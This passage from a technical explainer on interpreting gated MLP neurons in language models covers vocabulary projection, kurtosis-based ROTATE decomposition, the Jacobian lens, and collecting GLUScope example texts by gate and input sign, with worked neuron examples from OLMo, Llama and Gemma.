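The unembedding matrix holds a vector u_t for each token t, and the model's score for t is the dot product of u_t with the normalised final stream. Because the stream is a sum, the score is one too, and a neuron with activation a directly contributes

a × (w_out · u_t) / s

where s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, and u_t already includes that normalisation's gains. This additive structure also underlies the logit lens, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note in their survey of interpretability methods. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. Vocabulary projection applies the same matrix to a single weight vector.

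For w_out, the researcher calculates w_out · u_t for every token and sorts the results. Suppose the value for *Dublin* is 0.4, the activation is 5 and s is 2. The neuron adds 1 to the score of *Dublin*, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token whose score the neuron doesn't change. An activation of −5 would make *Dublin* about 2.7 times less likely by the same comparison. Both s and the size of the activation are the same for every token, so they don't affect the order of the list, but a negative activation reverses it. Only differences between tokens matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

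The calculation is the same for w_gate and w_in, but the result describes what the neuron responds to rather than what it promotes. A high value of w_gate · u_t for *Dublin* means that the gate value rises when the stream already contains the *Dublin* direction, for instance because earlier layers have begun to predict that word.

| Vector | Tokens at the top of the list | Tokens at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
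| w_out | a positive activation promotes them, a negative one suppresses them | a negative activation promotes them, a positive one suppresses them |
| w_gate | their directions in the stream raise the gate value | their directions lower the gate value |
| w_in | their directions raise the input value | their directions lower the input value |

For w_out and w_in, the bottom of the list matters as much as the top, because their joint sign is arbitrary and training can put a concept at either end. The *John* neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, promotes the tokens at the bottom of its output list. The gate vector has a fixed sign, and the top of its list shows what opens the gate, but the bottom can still be informative. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it whose gate vector responds to *ride*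 and *platform* and has a component that dampens the neuron in contexts about school.

### Embedding or unembedding

The token embeddings, with which the stream starts, could also serve for the comparison. For a reading vector, the choice between embedding and unembedding depends on what the stream contains at that depth. In the first layer, the stream is still mostly the current token's embedding, so the dot product of w_gate with a token's embedding is close to the gate value that the token would produce, up to normalisation and whatever the first attention layer has added. Older models also added a position vector to the embedding, but most current ones handle position inside the attention layers, which makes the embedding a better guide. Late in the model, the stream mostly represents the model's prediction of the next token, so the unembedding matrix is the natural choice. In the middle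 layers the choice is less clear, and it seems sensible to try both matrices and see whether either gives a coherent list.

Some models, including Gemma-2-2B-it, use the same vectors to embed and unembed tokens. A researcher then gets only one list of tokens, which cannot distinguish a neuron that reads "the current token is *until*" from one that reads "the next token is probably *until*". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on an early and a middle layer of Gemma (4 and 18), but only on middle-to-late layers of Llama (18 and 22), where the stream is better aligned with the unembedding matrix.

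For w_out, the unembedding matrix is the usual choice at any depth, but the result is less reliable in early layers. Projection treats all layers as if they shared one coordinate system. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), this works near the output but often fails earlier, where the model has not yet rotated its representations into output coordinates. The formula above also covers only the neuron's direct effect on the prediction. Most of a layer 4 neuron's influence may come from what the many later layers do with its output. For example, if it writes a direction that later neurons respond to as a signal that a capital city is needed, the tokens nearest to that direction may have nothing to do with capitals.

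### Kurtosis as a sign of one concept

Even in late layers, many lists look like a random selection of words. Avrahamy and colleagues looked for a number that would separate coherent vectors from mixed ones without anyone reading the lists, and settled on kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. If z_t is the projection score of token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, then

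kurtosis = mean of ((z_t − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis zero for a normal distribution. Because deviations from the mean are raised to the fourth power, a few outliers have a large effect. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, moving 50 tokens (0.05%) to a score of 10 raises the kurtosis from 0 to about 4.3. Moving them all to −10 would have the same effect, since the fourth power removes the sign. Skewness uses the third power, which keeps the sign, so it shows which end of the list the outliers are on.

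Mixing concepts lowers kurtosis for the same reason that the sum of many dice looks like a bell curve. If a vector is the sum of n equally strong parts whose scores vary independently across the vocabulary, its kurtosis is the average kurtosis of the parts divided by n. For example, mixing five concepts with a kurtosis of 20 each would give a kurtosis of 4. A high value therefore suggests that one small set of tokens dominates the vector. Those tokens may still be unrelated, because 50 unrelated words with a score of 10 would give the same kurtosis as 50 related words with that score.

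Avrahamy and colleagues checked the idea on real neurons using "concept vectors", output vectors that earlier work had found to each promote a specific concept. Removing these neurons makes the model worse at producing facts about that concept. Compared with random neurons from the same layers, the median concept vector was at the 90th percentile of kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. Some association was likely from the start, because concept vectors are known for coherent vocabulary projections. The comparison also shows only that coherent neurons tend to have high kurtosis, not how many high-kurtosis neurons are coherent.

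Kurtosis at least reflects something the model has learned. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis of output vectors was near zero before training and rose sharply early on. It ended up highest in the final layers and around layers 15 to 20, in the middle of the model. Other model families have a similar profile.

### How ROTATE splits a vector

If a mixed vector is a sum of coherent parts, it may be possible to recover the parts by looking for nearby directions with high kurtosis. ROTATE does this one direction at a time. It starts from a weight vector w and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

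−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards kurtosis, and the rest penalises moving away from w. Without the penalty, the search could end at any high-kurtosis direction in the model, whether or not the neuron used it. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. At 0.3, the best of the three values that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, raising the kurtosis from 4 to 49 offsets a penalty of 0.69, so the search would accept a v whose cosine with w is as low as 0.31. The directions ROTATE finds, which Avrahamy and colleagues call vocabulary channels, can therefore lie well away from the original vector.

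The search changes v through a Householder reflection, which mirrors w in the plane perpendicular to a learned vector h:

v = w − 2 × (w · h) / (h · h) × h

For example, with w = (1, 0) and h = (0.4, −0.8), v is (0.6, 0.8). A reflection keeps the length of w fixed, so the search can't raise its score by stretching the vector. It also takes little compute, because h has only as many entries as w, or 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, while a full rotation matrix would have nearly 17 million. A rotation requires two reflections, but one can already carry w to any vector of the same length, if h is the difference between the two vectors. As expected, two reflections performed no better than one in tests. The search starts from a random h and runs gradient descent for up to 3,000 steps.

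Repeating the search from new random starting points mostly finds the same direction again. Between rounds, ROTATE therefore masks every token whose score in the new channel is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean (four in the best setting), replacing its score with zero in all later rounds. Masked tokens no longer add to the kurtosis, so the next search has to find others. ROTATE also masks glitch tokens from the beginning. These tokens hardly appeared in training, and their vectors have extreme lengths. Without this masking, the search would quickly settle on them, which again shows that high kurtosis alone doesn't guarantee meaning.

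Independent component analysis, a classical technique with the same aim, usually subtracts each component from the vector before finding the next. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this, and it reconstructed the original vector less well than masking. The drawback of masking is that a token can drive only one channel. If *bank* belongs to both a money concept and a river concept, it will drive only the channel that ROTATE finds first.

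ROTATE runs for 50 rounds per weight vector. Together, the channels point almost the same way as the original vector, with a cosine above 0.95, and leave a remainder less than 30% as long as the original. The best setting in the parameter search still left a remainder of 28%, although an appendix describes the match as nearly perfect. The result is fairly stable. Four runs on 50 gate vectors found channels that matched across runs with an average cosine of 0.9, though not always in the same order.

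Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it shows what this adds to a plain word list. The table gives some of its channels.

| Vector | Channel tokens | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | *negative*, *Negative* | opens the gate when the text concerns negation or polarity |
| Gate | *until*, *Until* | opens the gate at expressions of time |
| Input | *negative*, *positive* | makes the input value positive |
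| Input | *until*, *Until* | makes the input value negative |
| Output, positive skewness | *negative*, *positive*; dashes; closing brackets in code | a positive activation promotes them |
| Output, negative skewness | *wasn't*, *didn't*; *until*, *hasta*; *wait*, *waiting* | a negative activation promotes them |

The neuron's activation is 2.76 on a line of C code full of comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817". The gate can open in both cases, and the sign of the input value determines which set of words the neuron promotes. A researcher who read only the top of each list would miss the negative case. The channels come from the weights alone, and the example texts are a check on them.

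### Tests of the channels

A channel could have a coherent word list and still have little to do with how the neuron behaves. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's own projection and found a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000. This shows, as they say, that ROTATE does more than reorder the neuron's top tokens. But tokens drawn at random would have a median rank of 128,000, so the word lists alone can't show that the channels belong to the neuron, and tests with the model running are needed.

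For these tests, the gate vectors of 100 random neurons from each of the four layers were split into channels. A language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most. The method needs data only to describe the channels, not to find them.

The faithfulness test checks whether a channel's description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model writes 40 examples that fit the description and 40 that don't, and the channel passes if the neuron's peak activation is significantly higher on the fitting ones. The completeness test takes 100 of the 1,000 texts that activate the neuron most and finds the channel that best matches the stream in each one. A judge model then has to pick that channel's description from a list of five, in which the other four descriptions come from different neurons.

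The comparison method uses existing sparse autoencoders that other groups trained on the models' residual streams. It treats the 15 features that align best with the neuron's gate vector as the neuron's channels, using either published descriptions or new ones written the same way as ROTATE's.

| Score | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
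| Faithfulness: autoencoder, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness: autoencoder, published descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness: random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness: ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness: autoencoder, new descriptions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Completeness: autoencoder, published descriptions | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
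| Completeness: random baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scores higher than the autoencoder features in every column, with faithfulness of 0.46 to 0.71 against 0.33 to 0.49. The features were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the whole stream, not to explain single neurons. The scores are moderate, and in both Gemma layers more than half of the channels fail the faithfulness test. The random baseline is also well above the 0.05 expected from the significance threshold, perhaps because sentences on almost any definite topic activate these neurons slightly more than the neutral sentences do. In a wider sweep of layers, completeness fell to 0.36 in layer 8 of Llama and 0.37 in layer 24 of Gemma.

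A further baseline provides evidence that the descriptions' scores don't come mainly from their example texts. It cuts the neuron's plain projection into successive slices of 50 tokens, treats each slice as a channel and describes it in the same way, example texts included. On 20 Gemma neurons, its faithfulness was only 0.10 and its completeness 0.04, both below chance. This also suggests that a plain word list carries little meaning beyond its first few dozen entries, although the average over all slices doesn't show how good the first slice is.

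Ablation tests the channels more directly. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating texts to the channel with the largest dot product with the stream. They then removed one channel from the gate vector by subtracting the vector's component along it. Removing the assigned channel drove the activation towards zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. Removing the assigned channel should have a large effect because of how it was chosen, but the selection does not guarantee that one channel out of 50 accounts for nearly all of the activation, or that removing the others does so little.

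The output vector needs a different test, because an activated neuron adds all of the vector's channels at once. Avrahamy and colleagues gave the model a prompt of repeated items (*cat* followed by *cat*, *135* by *135*) that ended in a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's vector at the first layer with a scaled-up copy of w_out, so that the model would "repeat" the vector in words. Removing a channel from w_out cut the share of that channel's tokens in the generated text by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised the first channel's share by 14% to 24% on average, though with a standard deviation of more than 50 points. The results show that the model can decode each channel's words from the output vector, and that the channels are mostly separate. They are weaker evidence about the neuron's normal effect, because the vector is normally hundreds of times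 smaller and is added to an existing residual stream at the neuron's own layer.

All of the reading-side scores concern w_gate. Avrahamy and colleagues chose it over w_in because the gate factor is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis. An input vector matters in both directions, so a test would have to treat positive and negative activations separately. ROTATE also works on w_in, and they used the w_in channels for the example above and for the separately tested merged neuron descriptions, but the faithfulness and completeness figures don't apply to w_in.

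They also note that ROTATE looks only for concepts that line up with the vocabulary, so it misses neurons that track a token's position or regulate the model's confidence, and that the main tests cover two layers in each of two models. ROTATE needs a moderate amount of computing time, about 3.8 hours on one H100 graphics card for a layer of Gemma and 6.7 hours for a layer of Llama. At that rate, all 32 layers of Llama would take about nine days.

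### The J-lens

ROTATE still relies on the unembedding matrix, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, drops this assumption. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to say them.

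A small change to the stream at layer ℓ and one token position alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. The effect is approximately linear and is described by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the final stream's entries with respect to those at layer ℓ. The Jacobian differs from text to text because later layers react differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer. Averaging separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in a particular context.

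To read a vector, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix. For an output vector, the score of token t is

u_t · (J_ℓ w_out)

When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is plain vocabulary projection, which in effect assumes that later layers pass the neuron's output on unchanged. The assumption is reasonable in late layers, because the residual stream carries a copy of the output to the end and few layers remain to change it. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones.

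The score also equals v_t · w_out, where v_t = J_ℓᵀu_t is the token's J-lens vector. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) calls the direction that most raises a token's score when added at a given layer a "writing vector", and derives it from the same lens. The writing vector is therefore a natural match for w_out, which the neuron adds to the stream. Calculating v_t · w_gate or v_t · w_in would show how much the gate or input reading changes when the stream contains v_t. But the lens is built from what happens after layer ℓ, and a gate vector may respond to information that has no tendency to make the model say anything, such as the spelling of the current word.

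The J-lens reads a vector using an average of slopes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* connects this average to the best linear readout, the matrix that predicts the final stream from the current one with the least squared error. The two would be the same if the streams followed a normal distribution, but real streams don't, so the J-lens only approximates the best linear readout. The tuned lens instead trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's final output, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer instead of showing the intermediate steps. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the J-lens comes from the model's own local behaviour and has no such training target.

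The main evidence for the lens comes from changing the stream, not from neurons. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and *spider* appears in the lens at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vector for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer became 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Later layers therefore use the J-lens vectors in the stream.

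Shone and Dunlap argue that much of the case against interpreting single neurons rests on what makes them activate, so they look instead at what each neuron contributes, by reading its output vector through the J-lens. The vector's sign still matters, and for the *John* neuron (number 2,760 in layer 28) the vector to read is −w_out. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they treat each neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to the stream to push the model towards some behaviour. Here the model itself adds the vector, and the neuron's two readings determine when and how strongly. When Shone and Dunlap pick neurons for practical tasks such as detecting harmful text, they combine the J-lens readout with the passages that activate the neuron most and an automated description of those passages, because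 the readout covers only what the neuron writes and they also need to know when it activates.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens also gives noisy readouts in roughly the first third of the model, so it doesn't help with the earliest layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the original work identified a range from 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which would be about layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer model. After that range the readouts converge on the coming output, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls them uninformative there. This is a drawback for studying hidden reasoning, but it matters less for reading an output vector in the last layers, because a neuron there can do little besides change the next token.

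A readout may also describe only a small part of a vector. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, sparse combinations of J-lens vectors never account for more than 10% of the variance in the stream. That part can be unusually influential. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping in the J-lens part of another item's representation brought that item into the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the rest of the representation, which was far larger, did so in 5%. A neuron whose output lies mostly outside the J-lens part may therefore affect the model in ways that never appear in the readout.

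Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives that distort the J-lens average. Their J++ lens groups similar streams, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns weights that mostly discard the bad groups. The result is again one matrix per layer, so it can replace J_ℓ in the formula above. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These are small, ungated models and the test used streams, so the result is weak evidence about output vectors in a model like Llama-3.1-8B. It is still a good reason to compare the J-lens with plain projection before relying on it in a small model.

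### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Where it works best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | weights and one matrix multiplication | output vectors in late layers; reading vectors where the stream matches the chosen matrix | early layers; vectors that mix concepts |
| ROTATE | weights and several hours of computation per layer | mixed vectors in middle-to-late layers | concepts outside the vocabulary; concepts that share tokens |
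| J-lens | weights and a one-time calculation over about 1,000 prompts | output vectors from the middle layers on | the first third of the model; possibly small models |

The J-lens takes less work to use than its requirements suggest, because the same set of matrices works for every neuron in a model. Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools, has a *jacobian lens* page with ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A sensible order is to project all three vectors first, then use the J-lens on w_out if the neuron is not in the last few layers, and use ROTATE only on vectors whose lists seem to contain several themes.

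The two newer methods solve different problems, and it may be possible to combine them. ROTATE needs a matrix of token vectors to calculate its scores, but its loss doesn't require that matrix to be the unembedding. If the matrix contained J-lens vectors instead, ROTATE would search for parts of w_out that have a coherent effect after the later layers have acted on them. Avrahamy and colleagues did not test this.

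All three methods produce lists of single tokens, which are poorly suited to a concept like "the second half of a quotation" or a name that takes four tokens to write. A neuron with an unreadable list may still have a simple function, and the texts that activate the neuron are a better place to start looking for it.

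## Collecting example texts for each sign combination

Researchers most often judge what a neuron does from a list of the texts that activate it most strongly. A single list can mislead for a gated neuron, because the same activation can come from two different combinations of gate value and input value. One remedy is to sort the tokens of a large corpus into the four sign combinations and rank the examples within each. For some neurons, the clearest examples come from a combination whose texts would never reach the top of an ordinary list.

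### The procedure

The researcher runs the model on the corpus and records each neuron's gate value, input value and activation at each token. The signs of the gate and input values determine which of the four combinations the token belongs to for that neuron. For each combination, a program counts the tokens and keeps a list of the activations with the largest absolute values, along with the text and position of each. When a new activation has a larger absolute value than the smallest one on the list, the program replaces the smallest with the new one.

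Saving every activation would be impractical. OLMo-7B has 352,256 gated neurons, so 20 million tokens produce about seven trillion activations. At two bytes each, these would fill 14 terabytes, and saving the gate and input values too would triple that. Storing only counts and short lists takes far less space.

Each text should appear only once in a list, since a page that repeats one phrase fifty times could otherwise fill it. Saving a few tokens after the one where the neuron activated also helps, because many neurons in late layers affect the prediction of the next word, and a researcher who sees only the text up to that point has to guess what that word was.

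### What an ordinary ranking leaves out

When the gate value is negative, the Swish factor is never larger than 0.28 in size, so the neuron needs an input value of at least 3.6 in size to reach an activation of size 1. In a GEGLU model, where the factor's maximum size for negative gate values is smaller, it needs about 5.9. For positive gate values, the factor has no upper limit. If a neuron's input values lie between −6 and 6 and its gate value sometimes reaches 4, its activation can be as large as 23.6 in size when the gate value is positive, but no larger than 1.7 when it is negative. If the researcher keeps only the 16 largest activations, all of them will almost certainly come from tokens with a positive gate value.

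Keeping separate lists for positive and negative activations doesn't solve the problem, because examples with two positive readings will usually fill the positive list and exclude those with two negative readings. If a neuron rarely or never has two positive readings, its positive list will instead consist of examples with two negative readings, and readers won't be able to tell this from the list.

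### GLUScope

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to separate the four sign combinations. They modelled it on Neuroscope, an older website that shows the top activating texts for neurons in a range of models. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, a version of OLMo-7B, on just over 20 million tokens from Dolma, OLMo's public training corpus. The sample contains 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, with longer texts cut off at that limit.

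For each neuron and sign combination, the data include how often the combination occurred, along with the average and the 16 most extreme values of four quantities: the gate value, the gate value after Swish, the input value and the activation. A neuron can therefore have up to 256 examples (4 combinations × 4 quantities × 16 values). Each example ends two tokens after the token of interest. A GLUScope page labels the combinations `gate+_in+`, `gate+_in-` and so on, and mostly uses TransformerLens's older hook names for the quantities.

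When the gate value is negative, the lists ranked by activation are the most useful, because a list ranked by gate value contains the most negative gate values, at which the neuron is practically switched off.

The frequencies count every token, however small the activation, so a combination could cover half the corpus and contribute almost nothing. Multiplying its frequency by its average activation shows how much it adds to or subtracts from the output vector's direction over the whole corpus.

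The full run took about five days on one A100 graphics card. The website shows only a few neurons, but the published data cover every neuron, and anyone can generate a page for another one in 30 to 60 seconds without repeating the run.

The data can also be used to compare neurons across a whole layer, for example to show that cos(in, out) correlates negatively with how often a neuron's gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze measured how often the gate is open by adding the frequencies of the two combinations with a positive gate value. Their sample code does this for layer 15.

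### The "again" neuron

Neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B is in the last layer, and its output vector is closely aligned with *again* and a few similar tokens. Gerstner and Schütze described it in both of their papers, but with opposite signs. The account below uses the GLUScope version, which reverses w_in and w_out when the gate-input cosine is negative. Converting the 2025 survey's values to this version reverses the signs of the input value and the activation, but not the gate value. The survey's largest positive activation, 5.12, is therefore −5.12 here, and its most negative activation, −3.48, is 3.48.

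In this convention, w_out points towards *again*, while w_gate and w_in both point away from it. The gate-input cosine is 0.72, the gate-output cosine is −0.72 and the input-output cosine is −0.85, so this is a depletion neuron. It seems to counteract whatever the stream contains about *again*.

Because the two reading vectors are similar, one would expect the gate value and the input value to have the same sign most of the time. If the stream pointed in a random direction, two vectors with cosine c would read it with the same sign with probability

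1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

which is 75% for a cosine of 0.72. In the corpus, the signs agree on at most 32% of tokens.

| Gate value | Input value | Share of tokens | Effect on *again* | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | suppresses it | the next word is usually an adverb such as *meanwhile*, *instead* or *later* |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | promotes it | *again* is often the next word or a plausible one, as after *once* |
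| positive | positive | part of the other 15% | promotes it | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | part of the other 15% | suppresses it | no clear pattern |

The prediction probably fails because real stream vectors are not spread evenly around zero. The two reading vectors are about 44 degrees apart, so some directions have a positive dot product with w_gate and a negative one with w_in. If most stream vectors share a component in such a direction, the gate will usually be open while the input value is negative.

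The largest activation in this common case, −5.12, is on a full stop before *Meanwhile*. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that the neuron suppresses *again* here so that the model doesn't confuse it with similar words that fit. When both readings are positive, the examples look unrelated to *again*. The strongest is on *door* before *often*, and the next is on the end of *volcanoes* before *body*. They suspect that, because the model has more concepts than dimensions, the stream sometimes drifts away from *again* for unrelated reasons and the neuron corrects the drift.

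The case with two negative readings is the easiest to understand. On a word like *once*, the stream already favours *again* to some degree, so both reading vectors, which point away from *again*, give negative values. Because both values are negative and the gate value is only mildly so, the activation is small and positive, and the neuron adds to *again*. The neuron therefore strengthens a prediction already in the stream, even though its weights place it in the depletion class.

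These activations never exceed 1.58, which is less than half the largest activation with two positive readings (3.48) and less than a third the size of the largest negative one. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a tool recording only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed them. They are still large enough to matter, because an activation of 1.58 requires an input value of −5.7 or lower, which means the input vector must be reading *again* quite strongly in these texts.

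The examples don't show what the neuron does in all 17.34% of cases, though. That share is about 3.5 million tokens, and *again* cannot be a plausible next word at one token in six. The 16 saved examples are the most extreme, and most of the others may have tiny activations or a different explanation. Gerstner and Schütze also did not switch the neuron off in these texts to see how far the probability of *again* would fall. They have good evidence that the neuron can promote *again* through a negative Swish value, but little evidence of how often this changes the model's prediction.

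Some other neurons in the survey are much simpler. The table below gives their largest activations in the same sign convention.

| Neuron | Main output token | cos(gate, in) | Largest positive activation | Largest negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | *review* | 0.53 | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | *well* | 0.48 | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | *these* | 0.50 | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| 30.10972 | *when* | 0.45 | 6.14 | −2.67 |
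| 31.9634 | *again* | 0.72 | 3.48 | −5.12 |

In the first four, the largest activation is positive, as one would guess from the gate-input cosine. The *again* neuron has the highest cosine of the five but is the only one for which this guess is wrong. Gerstner and Schütze also found that when one sign gives much larger activations, its examples are often easier to interpret. An ordinary ranking may therefore be adequate for many neurons, but a researcher can't tell which without looking at the other combinations. Gerstner and Schütze picked the five neurons for their readable output vectors, so they are not a random sample.

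### The "John" neuron

The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes *John*, which Shone and Dunlap call L28 n2760, has an open gate only when its activation is negative. On a GLUScope page, its column for two positive readings would therefore be empty. All of its positive activations must come from two negative readings, and the dip in Swish limits their size.

This makes the usual practice of reading only the top positive examples especially risky. For this neuron, those examples would show only what happens when the gate is slightly closed. They would leave out the negative activations, through which the neuron promotes *John*.

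Sorting the examples by sign would still not be enough to find the word. The neuron's two contexts, password cracking and the fourth Gospel, have little in common except the name that comes next, which has not yet appeared when the neuron activates. This may be why the automated description misses the name. Saving the model's most likely next tokens with each example would make the connection easier to spot. The actual next token also helps, but it may differ from the one the neuron promotes.

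### Evidence that small negative values matter

The *again* neuron is a single case, and its two-negative activations are small. Experiments that remove such values give stronger evidence that the model uses them.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (ICLR 2026) studies a small set of "Wasserstein neurons", whose values before the nonlinearity have a distribution far from the usual bell curve. The researchers set these neurons' negative gate values to zero and kept the positive ones. Since Swish(0) is zero, this amounts to giving the neurons a ReLU gate. Perplexity rose substantially, and the models did much worse on BLiMP and TSE, two tests of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. This suggests that Swish can't be treated as ReLU for practical purposes.

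The researchers applied the same change to many more neurons of other kinds, enough to raise perplexity by the same amount, and grammatical performance stayed largely intact. This comparison matters because a broken model might do badly on any test. On tests unrelated to grammar, the comparison change did more damage than the change to the Wasserstein neurons. The added prediction error from the Wasserstein neurons fell mainly on function words, such as determiners and prepositions. This is good evidence that some negative gate values carry information about syntax. It doesn't show which sign of the input value is involved, because zeroing the gate value removes both combinations at once.

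*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. The method keeps the most strongly activated neurons in each layer at each token and sets the rest to zero (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Removing about 92% of activations this way raised the loss by only 2.9%, but the paper also describes using "double-negative activations", where both signs are negative, to restore the model's reasoning.

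This fits the limit on the size of double-negative activations, since a rule that keeps the strongest activations will discard most of them. The loss is an average over all tokens, so it may rise very little even if the model loses an ability that depends on a small share of tokens. Double-negative activations may therefore matter more for reasoning than their size suggests. But the result concerns many neurons together and does not mean that each one has a readable role when both of its readings are negative.

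This result is in some tension with another finding by Tigges and colleagues, that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The two are compatible if many small contributions add up. A double-negative activation can also be extreme for its own neuron, as in the *John* neuron, where every activation at the positive end is double-negative.

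### Choosing the texts

The corpus has to be large enough to include rare uses of a neuron. If a pattern occurs independently at a rate p per token, a corpus of N tokens will contain it pN times on average. For a 95% chance of finding the pattern, pN must be about 3 to see it at least once and about 23 to fill a list of 16 examples. A corpus of 20 million tokens is therefore large enough to fill the list for a pattern that occurs about once every 870,000 tokens. Real patterns tend to cluster in a few texts, and each text counts only once, so the corpus actually needs to be larger than this estimate.

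Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode, which a small sample could easily miss. They used a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 500 times as large as GLUScope's, and could still write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in the corpus.

At GLUScope's speed, 10 billion tokens would take one graphics card almost seven years. Most of that time probably goes into keeping records on the neurons. Running a model with 7 billion parameters on 20 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which an A100 can do in roughly an hour at half precision. A researcher interested in only a few neurons can skip the records for all the others and process a much larger corpus in the same time.

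The choice of dataset also matters. Shone and Dunlap mention earlier evidence that explanations of neurons change with the dataset, which was one reason researchers moved away from studying neurons. The model's own training data are a good starting point, partly because they include text that a curated corpus would leave out. For example, the strongest examples for the *when* neuron (30.10972) include the fragment "puts you on multiple webpages at as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a program paraphrased "at once" word by word, and they found a similar text with "at when". The model had probably learned from such pages to predict *when* after *at*, a behaviour that would not show up in a corpus of well-edited prose.

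Training data are less suitable for learning how a neuron behaves in unfamiliar situations. Responding to Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to anticipate problems that nobody had yet seen in use. A neuron that matters in such a situation might have no strong examples in ordinary web text. For a chat model, it makes sense to add conversations in the model's own format, and the result on double-negative activations is a reason to include worked reasoning as well. Longer texts would also help, because a limit of 1,024 tokens excludes anything that depends on more distant context.

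Mixture-of-experts models need extra text, because a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If the expert receives one token in 32, a corpus of 20 million tokens gives the neuron about 625,000. The router's sorting can also make a neuron look more specialised than it is. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. GLUScope does not support these models directly.

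If a sign combination is rare, its list may contain only weak examples, and an apparent theme among them could be a coincidence. The researcher can look for more examples in texts of the same kind, or write some. For the *again* neuron, these could be sentences that break off after *once*, where the next word should be *again* in some and a different word in others. If a combination is common, its top 16 examples may not resemble the rest. A random sample from several ranges of activation would show how far down the list the pattern continues. The neuron viewer in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a tool for small models, shows examples from different ranges but doesn't separate the sign combinations.

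## Working out why the three vectors disagree

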